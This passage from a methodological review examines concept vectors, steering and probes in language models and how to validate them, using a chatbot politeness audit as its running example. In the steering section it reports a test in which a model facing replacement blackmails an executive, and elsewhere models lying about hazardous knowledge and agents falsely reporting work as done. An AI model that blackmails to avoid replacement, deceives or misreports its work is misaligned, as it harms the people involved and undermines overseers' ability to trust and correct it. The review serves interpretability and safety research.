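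They then scored 300 words not used to build the axes, 100 for each scale, and compared the scores with people's ratings. Across six models, the rank correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.84 for valence, 0.65 to 0.83 for arousal, and 0.57 to 0.71 for dominance.

These figures are for 50 words per pole. Liu and colleagues tried between 10 and 80 words. The correlations were unstable with few words, improved as they added more, and levelled off at around 50. A polite pole made up of "please", "thanks" and "sorry" has far fewer words than that. The lexicon made it easy to find 50 extreme words, but few constructs have such ratings.

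The test uses single words without context. It shows that the token rows reflect people's ratings, much as static word embeddings do, but it provides little evidence about activations in running text. The researchers grouped the test words by the scale on which each one stands out most, which probably also made the task easier.

A test of activations on sarcasm used 200 sets of three short texts and the smallest of the six models. In each set, the sarcastic text put a positive remark after a bad event, the sincere text put the same remark after a good event, and the openly negative text put a negative remark after the bad event. The valence score at the end was 0.19 lower for the sarcastic text than for the sincere one, on a scale from −1 to 1. The sarcastic and openly negative texts got similar scores.

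Liu and colleagues conclude that the score reflects the situation and not just the words. The score does respond to context, but this pattern would also appear if it depended on the event alone, because the two texts with similar scores include the same bad event. Adding texts with a negative remark after a good event would help separate the two explanations.

### Opposed token sets in Minerva-7B

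Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, used the margin to audit Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English. They wrote 124 pairs of prompts in twelve categories of professional risk. Each pair had a risky prompt and a control that differed only in the words that made the first prompt risky.

The model complied with both prompts in 59 of the 124 pairs and refused both out of caution in another 20. An evaluator who reads only the replies can't tell whether the model recognised the risk in these 79 pairs. Davide and Collovà detected refusals by their wording, so they may have missed some.

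They read the margin with a Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. It multiplies the activation by a matrix **J** that approximates the effect of the remaining layers:

zₜ = **u**ₜ · (**J** **h**)

Each pair's score was the risky prompt's margin minus the control's, averaged over the later layers. In four of the twelve categories, the model leaned significantly more towards caution on the risky prompts than on the controls. Only the differences for sycophancy and disclosure of confidential information remained significant after a correction for running twelve tests. Most categories had only ten pairs, so the lack of a significant result in the other ten categories doesn't show that the model misses those risks.

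Even in the two successful categories, the margin could reflect the risky words themselves. A prompt that mentions a confidential file may raise the scores of cautious tokens by association, whether or not the model then evaluates the risk. Davide and Collovà describe this part of the audit as purely correlational.

### What steering adds

A correlation between a score and an output leaves open whether the model uses the direction that the score measures. Researchers test this by changing the activation and leaving the prompt alone. They can steer with the vector or remove it:

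steering: **h** + αR **v̂**

removal: **h** − (**h** · **v̂**) **v̂**

Here **v̂** is the concept vector scaled to length 1, R is the typical length of an activation, and α is the strength. Adding any large vector can disturb a model, so the experiment needs a limit on strength and a control. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), which steers models with a vector that contrasts positive with negative passages, caps the strength at a level where the text stays coherent and generates random directions as controls.

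Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with 35 emotion vectors while it read half of the 64 activities. "Blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points means that an activity previously chosen half the time would be chosen 77% of the time. The more positively a vector had correlated with Claude's preferences earlier, the more steering with it tended to raise the ratings (a correlation of 0.85 across the 35 vectors). This makes it much less likely that the earlier correlations were a by-product of wording.

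They also steered an early version of the model in a test where an AI assistant learns that it will be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72%, and subtracting "calm" raised it to 66%. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" reduced it to 0%.

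The steering results have not reproduced as well as the correlations. Hong's Llama model passed most of the earlier checks. The intended emotion ranked first in 9 of 12 implied scenarios, and 19 of 24 trends in the number tests had the expected sign. But when Hong steered the model, the effects correlated at −0.96 with the earlier correlations between emotions and preferences, compared with 0.85 for Claude. Steering with emotions that had correlated with preferred activities slightly lowered the model's preference for those activities.

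Hong suggests that positive steering makes Llama reject unsafe activities more strongly, and treats the high correlation as evidence of a robust causal structure. This is hard to accept because the effects are so small. Steering with "content" lowered the ratings by 4.6 points, which reduces an activity's chance of winning an even choice from 50% to 49.3%. The correlation describes only the order of these near-zero effects. The effects may be this small because Hong steered at one layer, while Anthropic steered at several.

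*Gemotions* repeated the blackmail test with 100 runs per condition. The blackmail rate was 86% without steering, 89% with "desperate" added, 91% with "calm" subtracted and 82% with "calm" added. All three changes were in the expected direction, but even the largest gap, the 9 points between subtracting and adding "calm", was about as large as its margin of error. The high starting rate also left little room for an increase.

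#### Information that a model may not use

A probe is a classifier trained on activations to predict a label, and its weights define a direction much as a concept vector does. A probe can be accurate even if the model never uses the information the probe detects. Davide and Collovà give Minerva as an example.

The researchers took 25 facts and wrote five prompts for each that contained a falsehood. The model accepted the falsehood in 29 of the 125 prompts, mostly when the prompt presupposed it, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" In 25 of those 29, the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens at some point in layers 19 to 29. The researchers take this to mean that the model knew the answer and suppressed it. Association could also explain the result, since a question about a capital of France would probably raise the score of "Paris" in any case.

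They then removed various directions from those layers for these 25 prompts.

| Direction removed | Replies changed | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The false answer's token | 22 | 11 |
| The right answer's token | 12 | 0 |
| A random direction | 7 | 0 |
| The probe for true and false premises | 3 | 0 |

The probe, which detects whether a premise is false, was 77% accurate at layer 10, but removing its direction restored no correct answers. Davide and Collovà conclude that a concept can be decodable without controlling the output. That general warning is correct, but their experiment is a weak test of it. The probe was only about 61% accurate in the layers where they removed its direction. More importantly, if the model used that signal, removing it should make the model accept more falsehoods, not restore correct answers. A better test would remove the direction on prompts where the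 model does correct the falsehood, and see whether the corrections stop.

When the researchers removed the right answer's direction for 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly, the answer disappeared from 99 replies. In one reply, the model wrote that the Mona Lisa was painted by "an Italian artist named Italian painter". Removing a token's direction evidently stops the model from writing that word. The 11 corrections may therefore have happened because the model could no longer write the false answer, even if its internal representation of the facts hadn't changed.

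### Why a causal effect doesn't prove the label

Steering shows that a direction affects the output. Researchers name the direction based on the texts they used to build it, but steering adds everything those texts had in common.

The tokens that Claude's "desperate" vector promotes include "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt". Stories about desperate people presumably also contain deadlines and broken rules. The blackmail and cheating results would fit the label "urgency" or "willingness to break rules" just as well. Comparing the "desperate" vector with vectors from stories about calm people with deadlines, and from stories about cheerful rule-breakers, would help to decide between the labels.

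The other emotions provide some evidence that the effects are specific. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the results don't come simply from making the model's tone more cheerful or gloomy, or from disturbing the model. But a label can be a poor guide to behaviour. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model's reasoning showed few moral reservations, so that vector may have more to do with hesitation than with nerves. Adding a little "angry" increased blackmail, but adding a lot reduced it because the model told the whole company about the affair instead. An auditor who looked only at the blackmail rate would have concluded that strong anger made the model safer.

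A direction can also combine describing something with doing it. Kutsyk and Zieliński tried to get a model to report a hidden habit, such as switching to French, by training it to keep its activations close to the habit's direction. The model could then start writing in French instead of saying that it does so. They separated the two using 168 pairs of replies with the same content, where one reply mentioned an attribute in plain English and the other displayed it. The emotion vectors come from stories about characters, and similar pairs could show how much of each vector represents describing an emotion and how much represents expressing one.

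In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) accept that the emotion vectors influence Claude's output but dispute the name "functional emotions". They argue that human emotions involve interpreting a situation flexibly and then temporarily reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation. Brain-imaging studies have not found a consistent pattern for each emotion, so a consistent "fear" vector looks to them more like the learned meaning of a word than a state of fear.

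Part of this dispute is about definitions. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean human-like patterns of expression and behaviour that depend on representations of emotion concepts, and their steering results support the claim that the model has them. Goldenberg and Gross require more, and say that Claude shows no narrowing of attention. They infer this from the fixed structure of the model's computation and did not measure attention. But a model's attention weights depend on its activations, so steering could change them. Researchers could test this by adding the "afraid" vector and measuring whether, and for how long, the model attends more to the threatening parts of a text.

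## Does a direction in the activations track the concept or the words that go with it?

Steering with the "desperate" vector changed Claude's behaviour, but the stories used to build that vector shared other features besides desperation, most obviously words. Similarly, a politeness vector built from polite and rude stories could respond to courtesy, or just to "please", "sorry" and the words that usually appear near them. A vector that tracked courtesy and one that tracked those words would separate similar polite and rude stories about equally well.

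A direction that tracks vocabulary has the weaknesses of a word list. In an audit of politeness, it would count "Please stop wasting my time" as polite and miss politeness that a chatbot expressed in new ways.

Scherbakov and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on this question. Their data set, Feature Stories, has about two million short stories covering 1,036 pairs of opposites. For each pair, a language model made up a situation and wrote two stories from it, for example one in which a character admits an error and one in which the character hides it. Five languages, ten genres, ten situations and two story-writing models give 1,000 stories per side. They averaged activations over the stories, much as Anthropic did for emotions, and subtracted one side's average from the other's. They did this in the base and chat versions of Qwen 3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, six models with 8 to 9 billion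 parameters.

Since the two stories share a situation and characters, the subtraction should cancel most of the topic leakage that affects text embeddings, but it can't cancel words that appear in only one kind of story. For example, "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of the 200 about hiding one.

### Stability depends partly on vocabulary

Vectors built from only eight stories per side can classify well and still point in quite different directions. Some concept pairs need many more stories than others before the direction stabilizes, and these tend to be pairs whose two sides use similar words (rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.65 in absolute value across three models). Truthfulness versus lying, loyalty versus betrayal, and egoism versus altruism were among the slowest 5% of pairs to stabilize in all three models.

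A vector for lying needs more examples than a vector for most other concepts. We would expect this if the vectors partly track vocabulary, since the two sides of the contrast use similar words. But two sides that use similar words may also be closer in meaning, which would make the direction harder to estimate even if the vectors didn't track vocabulary.

### Words alone separate the stories

Scherbakov and colleagues also applied their method to word counts. They turned each English story into a list of weighted counts of its words and two-word phrases, averaged the lists for each side of a pair, and subtracted one average from the other. The word-count direction separated unseen stories with a median AUROC of 0.986 and scored above 0.90 for 92% of the pairs. Removing 107 common function words, such as "the" and "was", lowered the median only to 0.984.

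Activation vectors built from 128 stories per side had a median AUROC of 0.985 to 0.997 on unseen stories. Word counts also score close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a difference between the two methods. High accuracy on Feature Stories therefore can't show whether a vector relies on vocabulary or goes beyond it.

The pairs that words separate poorly are more informative. The word-count direction scored only 0.719 for egoism versus altruism and 0.834 for truthfulness versus lying. If activations separated these stories much better, that would be good evidence that they track something beyond word choice. However, the study reports the vectors' accuracy mainly as medians over all the pairs, which can't show how well the vectors separate these few.

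How much activations can improve on word counts depends on the concept. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier that used only single words and two-word phrases detected toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98. For sentiment, it reached 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a method based on activations. Toxic text can often be recognized from single words such as slurs, whereas sentiment can depend on how words combine, as in "not bad".

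In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison for harmful requests. Probes trained on activations were over 98% accurate at telling harmful requests from harmless ones drawn from the same data sets. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was over 95% accurate in most of the same tests.

### What masking leaves in place

Scherbakov and colleagues tested whether a vector depends on a few words. For each of ten pairs, they found the 30 words most typical of each side, replaced all 60 with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place", and rebuilt the vector in Qwen3-8B from 200 English stories per side. As a control, they replaced 60 other words instead.

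Eight of the ten vectors kept a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with their originals. The cosine fell to 0.91 for universalism and 0.78 for "utilitarian push", but stayed at or above 0.98 for all the controls. A cosine of 0.95 means that about 10% of the vector's squared length is now orthogonal to the original, and a cosine of 0.78 means about 39%.

The test shows that most of the vectors don't depend on a few dozen words. The researchers take it as a sign that the vectors capture the concept and not only its typical vocabulary, which goes a little too far, because every synonym outside the top 30 stays in place. Masking "sorry" and "admit" would not remove "my fault", and might not remove "admitted", since the program replaced only whole words. Masking also leaves the plot intact. A story in which someone confesses to a manager still contains the meeting, the confession and the manager's reaction,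 all described in words that rarely occur in a story about a cover-up.

A simple extra check would be to rerun the word-count classifier on the masked stories. If it still scored around 0.98, masking would have removed very little of the vocabulary difference, and the high cosines would be unsurprising.

Another approach is to remove word identity from the activations. For each of 62 words, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) subtracted the average activation for the word's synonyms from the average for the word itself, which removes most of the meaning and leaves the word's form. These differences lay largely in a small part of the activation space. Removing 20 directions, at most 1% of the space, cut the effect of word form by 37% to 51% in GPT-2 and Pythia-1B. An auditor could remove such directions and measure how accurate a concept vector remains. But the two models are small and old,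 and the vector could still respond to the meaning of single words such as "sorry".

### Changing the concept and keeping the words

The Tylenol test avoids the vocabulary problem by changing only a number. Scherbakov and colleagues repeated it with Tylenol, ibuprofen and cough syrup, and added a control in which the user reports how many steps they walked. In each of three models, they found vectors whose scores rose with the dose of each drug but hardly changed with the number of steps.

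Vocabulary can't explain this result. However, the researchers chose the two vectors per model that showed the pattern most strongly, from a set of 1,036. The test therefore shows only that some directions respond to a dangerous dose, not that a vector chosen in advance to represent fear does.

For *Whether, Not Which* (2026), the clinical psychologist Keeman wrote 96 short scenes without emotion words, each conveying one of eight emotions through events alone. In one, a table is set for two, with one plate untouched, beside a photo and a small urn. Probes distinguished these scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly in all six models tested. The probes also gave 24 equally detailed neutral stories an average probability of only 0.04 of being emotional, so they weren't just detecting vivid writing.

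Telling the eight emotions apart was harder. Probes trained and tested on the scenes had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99, compared with more than 0.99 on ordinary text that names emotions. Probes trained on the ordinary text fell to between 0.81 and 0.94 when applied to the scenes, while those trained on the scenes scored 0.92 to 0.96 on the ordinary text. A probe trained on text full of emotion words evidently relies partly on those words. In four of the six models, the activations also clustered more by the text's collection than by its emotion.

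Keeman concludes that the results rule out keyword spotting, but they only rule out a probe that recognises emotion words like "devastated". Keeman checked the scenes against lists of 20 to 25 terms per emotion, and lists that short miss a lot. A probe could also respond to words tied to the situation, like "urn". Barenholtz's averaged word vectors could identify emotions in stories that never named them. Keeman's design reduces this problem by giving each emotion three topics, so that grief also covers a ruined career, where "urn" would not appear. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) expands the collection to 480 items of varying intensity, which should allow stricter tests.

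#### Identical lies and honest denials

The most demanding test compares replies that are identical word for word. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses replies in which models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Some denials are honest, and others are lies, because the model had given the answer when under no pressure to hide it.

Researchers built directions for deception by having each model play deceptive and honest characters and taking the difference between the average activations for the two. One direction seemed to detect the lies better after they added characters who feign ignorance. But nearly all the lies were denials of knowledge (125 of 139 for Llama 3.3 70B), so checking only for such denials gave an AUROC of 0.916.

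The researchers then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, that left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. On these replies, the three main role-play directions did no better than random directions in Llama and Qwen, and reached only the edge of the random range in Gemma. In Mistral, one of the three did better than chance.

A direction built with fixed wording did somewhat better. The researchers had Claude Opus write 60 questions the models could answer and 60 that nobody could. They then inserted the same denials after every question and subtracted one set's average activations from the other's. The direction separated lies from identical honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth. The wording of the questions could explain part of this separation, since a classifier given only the questions told the two kinds apart 95%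 of the time.

An auditor could test a politeness vector in the same way. "Thank you for your patience" is courteous after a short delay but can be insulting after the company has lost an order three times. If the vector gives the sentence the same score in both cases, it is responding to the wording rather than to whether the sentence is polite in context.

### Steering and the concept's vocabulary

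Scherbakov and colleagues also tested whether steering only makes a model use words typical of the concept. For 20 pairs, they listed the 20 words most typical of the concept's stories and counted them in text from Qwen3-8B. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, rated each text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, stayed on the prompt and read fluently. The steering score combines the three ratings.

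| Steering strength | Share of listed words | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87% | not given |
| 0.1 | 2.26% | 1.19 |
| 0.25 | 2.83% | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 3.99% | 1.35 |

At the highest steering strength, the listed words became more common for all 20 pairs. But the pairs with the largest increases didn't reliably have the best steering scores (rank correlation of 0.36). The researchers conclude that using more of the concept's words doesn't by itself mean better steering.

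That is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the vectors capture more than word use. With 20 pairs, a correlation of 0.36 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.7. The score also includes fluency, which falls as steering gets stronger, so a text could express the concept more strongly through its vocabulary and its score might still barely rise. Correlating word use with the concept rating alone would be more informative, although the judge may also be responding to the words.

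Steering can also change a vector's score without a visible change in the concept. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered models with vectors for mathematical concepts, then had the model reread its own text without steering and computed the vector's score. In one setting the score rose by 0.21 standard deviations, but a judge comparing the steered and unsteered texts answered "same" in 95% to 98% of cases. The shift is small, so the judge may have missed a slight change in the concept. Or the score may have risen because of some feature of the text that a reader would not call the concept. An auditor who validates a vector by steering with it and then scoring the output with the same vector would not notice when the score rises without a visible change in the concept.

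### Warmth, empathy and general goodness

A vector that tracks more than word choice may still track a neighbouring concept. In Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth versus coldness has a cosine of 0.943 with the one for empathy versus indifference and 0.850 with the one for care versus harm. The warmth vector's median cosine with the other vectors is 0.163.

Scherbakov and colleagues built each vector twice, from separate halves of the stories, and found that the gap between nearest neighbours was always more than 2.4 times the estimated error. The warmth and empathy vectors are therefore different, but discriminant validity also requires their scores to differ enough to tell the two concepts apart. If activations varied equally in every direction, scores on these two vectors would correlate at 0.943 and share 89% of their variance. An auditor who reported that a chatbot had become warmer could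 almost as well have reported that it had become more empathetic.

People would also rate warmth and empathy similarly, so their vectors should overlap somewhat. It is more worrying when concepts that people do distinguish share a component. The direction that accounts for the most squared length (which the paper calls energy) across all 1,036 vectors runs from good to bad. It accounts for 22.8% to 24.6% of the total, depending on the model, so a typical vector's cosine with it is nearly 0.5 in absolute value. In Llama, the vector for earning trust versus breaking trust has a cosine of 0.90 with this direction, so about 81% of its squared length is general goodness. The cosine for collaboration versus sabotage is 0.87.

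This happens even though every concept has a named opposite. The researchers chose that design partly because a "calm" vector measured against the average of mostly negative emotions would largely reflect pleasantness. But trust is also more positive than betrayal, so subtracting one vector from the other keeps that difference.

The component differs from ordinary positive sentiment. A sentiment direction built from Amazon reviews (five-star minus one-star) had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the average concept vector in the middle layers. So a chatbot that merely sounds cheerful might not score much higher on trust, but one that writes about kind and responsible people probably would, whether or not its own replies were trustworthy.

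The overlap affects steering too. *Stories in Space* (2026), a study of how models interpret stories as they unfold, found that steering for sadness also changed the model's estimates of anger, which it calls entanglement.

Single scores are also hard to interpret. In one of Scherbakov and colleagues' case studies, three models acting as coding agents worked on tasks that no correct program could pass, and the score for fear rose in all three as they kept failing. The researchers call this consistent with a response that builds up over repeated failures. But a transcript that fills up with failed tests would probably also raise scores for pessimism, helplessness and other negative concepts. The researchers acknowledge that a high score can come from a nearby or correlated direction.

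### Honesty or obedience?

In lie detection, obedience seems to be the concept most often confused with honesty. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on models playing characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther. For each question, the same model gave a false answer in character and a true one as an ordinary assistant.

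Most of the probes separated true answers from false ones well. But only the false answers came with instructions to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instructions. The researchers therefore placed both kinds of answer after the same character's instructions.

In another test, the false answer followed a formatting rule and the true one broke it. When asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model replied either "[11]" or "(13)". These are some of the AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means that the probe ranks false answers as more truthful than true ones.

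| Training data for the probe | Separate instructions | Same instructions | Truth breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements made under orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| True and false replies to identical prompts | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
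| The researchers' new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Two of these probes fall below chance once the instructions are the same. The next two still work in that test, but this doesn't prove that they track truth, because they fail almost completely when truth and obedience conflict.

The new probe's training data included true answers that break an instruction, so its perfect score in the last column is expected. Its 0.98 with shared instructions is better evidence, because those characters weren't in its training data. There are probably other confusions that nobody has tested for. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the formatting test and two similar ones, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the same instructions.

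### From stories to natural text

Concept vectors transfer very well within Feature Stories. When Scherbakov and colleagues built a vector without one language and tested it on that language, the median AUROC was 0.997 to 0.999. The median was 0.999 or higher for a left-out genre and 0.993 to 0.998 for the other story-writing model.

These tests are less strict than they sound, because the left-out stories followed the same one-sentence description of the pair and both story-writing models worked from the same prompt. The direction also varied with the model that wrote the stories. Vectors built from the two models' stories had a cosine of only about 0.87 with each other, although each vector could classify the other model's stories almost perfectly.

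To test the vectors on natural text, the researchers took 128,000 chatbot conversations and 128,000 web passages. They ranked each collection by every vector and kept the 128 highest-scoring texts (the top 0.1%) for each side of each pair. In each text, they marked as many as five places where the score was most extreme, and gpt-oss-120b judged whether these expressed the concept. A text passed if at least one place marked for the correct side clearly expressed it.

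Between 49% and 54% of the texts passed. Every pair had at least one confirmed example in each model family, which the researchers describe as reliably identifying the concepts in natural text.

That claim needs a recall figure, which this test can't provide. Suppose 64 of the top 128 texts for politeness are polite. If the whole collection contains 100 polite texts, the top 128 include 64% of them, but if it contains 10,000, they include only 0.64%. Nobody judged the other 127,872 texts, so we can't know which figure is closer.

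The false-alarm rate works out to about 0.05%, or 64 wrong texts out of nearly 128,000, but it is low because the researchers looked at so few texts. Even picking 128 texts at random would give a rate of only about 0.1%. An auditor who wants to catch most polite replies would need a much lower cut-off, and the study gives no false-alarm rate at that cut-off.

The pass rate of about 50% is also hard to interpret because the judge didn't assess randomly chosen texts for comparison. With five marked places per text, a judge who wrongly accepted each one 13% of the time would pass half of all texts. The prompt also told the judge which side each place was meant to express, which may have encouraged agreement. A 50% pass rate would be a strong result for a rare concept such as a hidden backdoor in code, because random texts would almost never pass, but a weaker one for formality, because many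 random texts would pass.

We couldn't infer recall from the AUROC either. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification, such as an AI agent reporting work it hasn't done, and found an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the cases with a cut-off that flags 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% with a cut-off that flags 1%.

### Probes on unfamiliar data

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested probes on data that differ more from the training examples. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts using 18 data sets with about 105,000 prompts. When training and test prompts came from the same data sets, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.996. When Fomin held out each data set in turn and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

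Six of the data sets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so recognising the data set was often enough to get the label right. A separate classifier identified a prompt's data set 96.6% of the time. Fomin found that 28% to 44% of the malicious-prompt classifiers' top features lost their predictive value or changed sign when a particular data set was left out of training. Standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples or removing the directions that identify a data set, did not close the gap.

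Similarly, a politeness vector could track the chatbot version rather than politeness if most of the polite examples come from the old chatbot and most of the rude ones from the new chatbot.

Wang and colleagues found much larger failures. They trained probes on harmless instructions plus one of two sets of harmful questions, then tested them on harmful requests from other sources. The probes caught between 0.4% and 43.4% of the requests in one collection and between 0% and 30.5% in another. A badly placed cut-off could explain some of this, but not all of it. A probe can rank requests correctly and still miss harmful ones if its cut-off is too high for the new data. But one of the Llama 70B probes flagged 5.4% of a new set of harmless requests and only 0.4% of the harmful ones, which wouldn't happen at any cut-off if the probe ranked them correctly.

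The researchers traced the problem partly to sentence patterns. They had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless without changing their structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the edited requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also reworded the edited requests, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%. Individual words also contributed to the problem, and the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless *XSTest* prompts, such as the one about killing a Python process.

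Good transfer between topics is weak evidence that a probe tracks the concept if the format stays the same. *Rift* (2026) trained a lie detector on one topic (geography, science or history) and tested it on the other two, with an AUROC of 1.0 every time. But all the lies came from prompts that began with an invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. The probe may have learned the template, a possibility acknowledged in the paper.

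Some detectors do seem to transfer to new data sets. *DRIFT* (2026) trained a detector of untruthful answers on each of four data sets, tested it on the others and reports strong results. It fixed the layer in advance instead of choosing the best one for each test, which makes the results more credible. It recommends using a single detector on varied queries without retraining. That may work for factual questions, but four data sets are too few to support it for other kinds of text.

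A probe that learned the right concept can still do poorly on unfamiliar text. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, negation, unusual word order and translation into French or Spanish, and trained new probes on each altered version. Three methods of telling true statements from false ones had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original statements from one data set, but all did worse as the text became less like what the model normally reads. Since the probes had trained on the altered text, the model's activations must have separated true from false less clearly. An auditor could have the same problem with messages from customers who make typos, even with a perfectly chosen vector.

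*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's models perform poorly on long contexts and multi-turn conversations. This matters for customer complaints, which usually run to more than one message.

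## How should an auditor validate a measure and correct its errors?

An auditor can't infer from a published accuracy figure how well a measure works on two new versions of a chatbot, so the auditor has to test it on those versions' replies. Many researchers who measure concepts in text report no such test.

### What researchers do in practice

*Grounding the Comparative Turn in Communications* reports that only 54% of computational text articles in leading communication journals include any form of validation, and a single check would count. It cites *Tools of the Trade* (Stecker, Balluff and colleagues, 2024), which examined 406 articles from leading social science journals between 2016 and 2020, mainly to see whether they named their software.

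*Grounding the Comparative Turn in Communications* also draws on a review of 854 text studies from the same years. About 30% of the studies compared their scores with other measures that should agree or disagree with them, and 10% reported validating their modelling choices. The paper is about comparing countries and languages. Such comparisons, like comparisons of two chatbot versions, require a measure that relates to the concept in the same way in each case.

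More validation doesn't necessarily lead to shared standards. In *Beyond standardization*, Bernhard-Harrer, Ashour and colleagues (2025) reviewed 789 studies that used topic models, which sort texts into themes without predefined categories. They counted 138 validation methods and found no sign that researchers were settling on particular ones. Only 23% of the studies with a social science question calculated error rates against a standard such as human labels. The true share is probably lower, because the search only included studies whose text contained a form of the word "valid".

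The researchers argue that no single standard could suit topic models, because they are meant to discover themes and different sets of themes can be useful. That argument doesn't apply to a politeness score, because the auditor chose the concept before measuring anything.

Evidence that a score doesn't merely reflect topic or style is the scarcest. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) coded 17 influential papers that proposed measures of social concepts. Eleven fully reported reliability, but only one fully established agreement with an independent measure, and none fully ruled out that the score tracked something else, such as topic. The coding was strict, and the researchers acknowledge that independent double-coding would make it more reliable.

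### What evidence to collect

ValiText, the framework that Birkenmaier and colleagues first published as *ValiTex*, calls for three kinds of evidence. Substantive evidence justifies how the construct is defined and the measure designed. Structural evidence comes from inspecting how the measure behaves, and external evidence comes from comparing its scores with independent information.

For a word list, the recommended structural checks include counting how many words match in each text, reading the highest-scoring texts and looking for groups of texts with unusual errors. The only recommended external check is a comparison with human labels. Tests that alter sentences, for example by adding negations, are optional, which seems too lenient for a measure of politeness.

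Birkenmaier and colleagues warn that external evidence isn't enough by itself, because a badly biased measure can still correlate with the criterion. Li and colleagues give the example of a toxicity classifier that agrees with human labels partly because both treat African American dialect as toxic. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (2026) objects that even ValiText doesn't test whether a measure responds to the parts of the construct. The paper describes a prompt meant to detect original arguments in students' notes. Judging originality requires comparing the note with the text the student was reading, but the prompt checked for vocabulary instead.

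The checklists in Birkenmaier's *ValiText* tutorial (2024) cover word lists, trained classifiers, prompted language models and topic models, but not centroids, which the five "validity cards" in *The Proxy Presumption* do cover. The last column applies these cards to the chatbot.

| Card | What to report | Politeness audit |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Agreement between scores from slightly different set-ups | Change the encoder or the seed words |
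| Convergent validity | Agreement with an independent measure | Compare with readers' ratings |
| Discriminant and incremental validity | How well topic, length and style predict the score, and what the score adds to them | Predict readers' ratings with and without the score |
| Known groups | The gap between clear high and low cases | Compare courteous and curt versions of the same answers |
| Prediction | A link with an expected outcome, and none with an implausible one | Complaints about rudeness, but not about late parcels |

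Unreliable ratings limit how strongly any measure can correlate with them. If the readers' average ratings have a reliability of 0.64, even a perfect measure would correlate with them at only √0.64, or 0.80.

Li and colleagues tried the stability and discriminant cards on a measure of gratitude, using Reddit comments that people had labelled. Eight variants of the measure agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.85. Length and style explained only 2% of the variation in the scores, but "topic" explained 78%. Adding the score to these features raised the AUROC for gratitude from 0.966 to 0.983.

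The 78% may mean little because the topic features came from the words in the comments, including "thanks". These features predicted gratitude almost perfectly without the score, so they must have contained much of the construct. An auditor can avoid this problem by taking the topic from the customer's message instead of the chatbot's reply.

Li and colleagues also propose "counterfactual neutralization", in which a language model rewrites a text to remove the construct while keeping the subject, and the auditor subtracts the new text's score from the original's. If a reply about a refund scores 0.62 for politeness and its neutral version scores 0.55, the reply's corrected politeness score is 0.07. The idea is sensible, but the paper doesn't test it. A rewrite that removes courtesy will also usually shorten the reply.

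### A procedure for the politeness audit

For the chatbot, these recommendations can become one procedure. The company is worried about rudeness, so the measure now flags impolite replies.

1. Define impoliteness in writing, including hard cases such as condescension and curt refusals, and say which customers' judgement matters. Have two people label about 50 replies. If they often disagree, rewrite the definition before building anything.
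2. Send the same customer messages to both versions and draw a random sample of replies from each. Include conversations with several turns, because complaints often have them.
3. Shuffle the replies and have at least three people code each one without knowing its version or its score. Report their agreement for each version separately.
4. Use half of the coded replies to choose the words or seeds, the encoder and the cut-off. Write these down, along with the smallest difference between versions that would matter to the company, and then stop adjusting.
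5. Calculate the error rates on the other half, separately for each version.
6. Check whether errors are more common for some topics or lengths, and whether the score still predicts the readers' labels among replies of similar topic and length.
7. Repeat the coding and testing whenever the company changes the model or uses it for a new purpose.

Step 4 matters because a cut-off that suits one sample partly fits chance features of that sample. An auditor who can still move the cut-off after seeing the comparison can also choose the result, much as Chan and colleagues could choose among 37 sentiment scores.

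### Correcting a rate for known errors

A measure's sensitivity and specificity determine how far the share of replies it flags differs from the true share of impolite replies. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of impolite replies that the measure flags. Specificity is the share of all other replies that it leaves unflagged.

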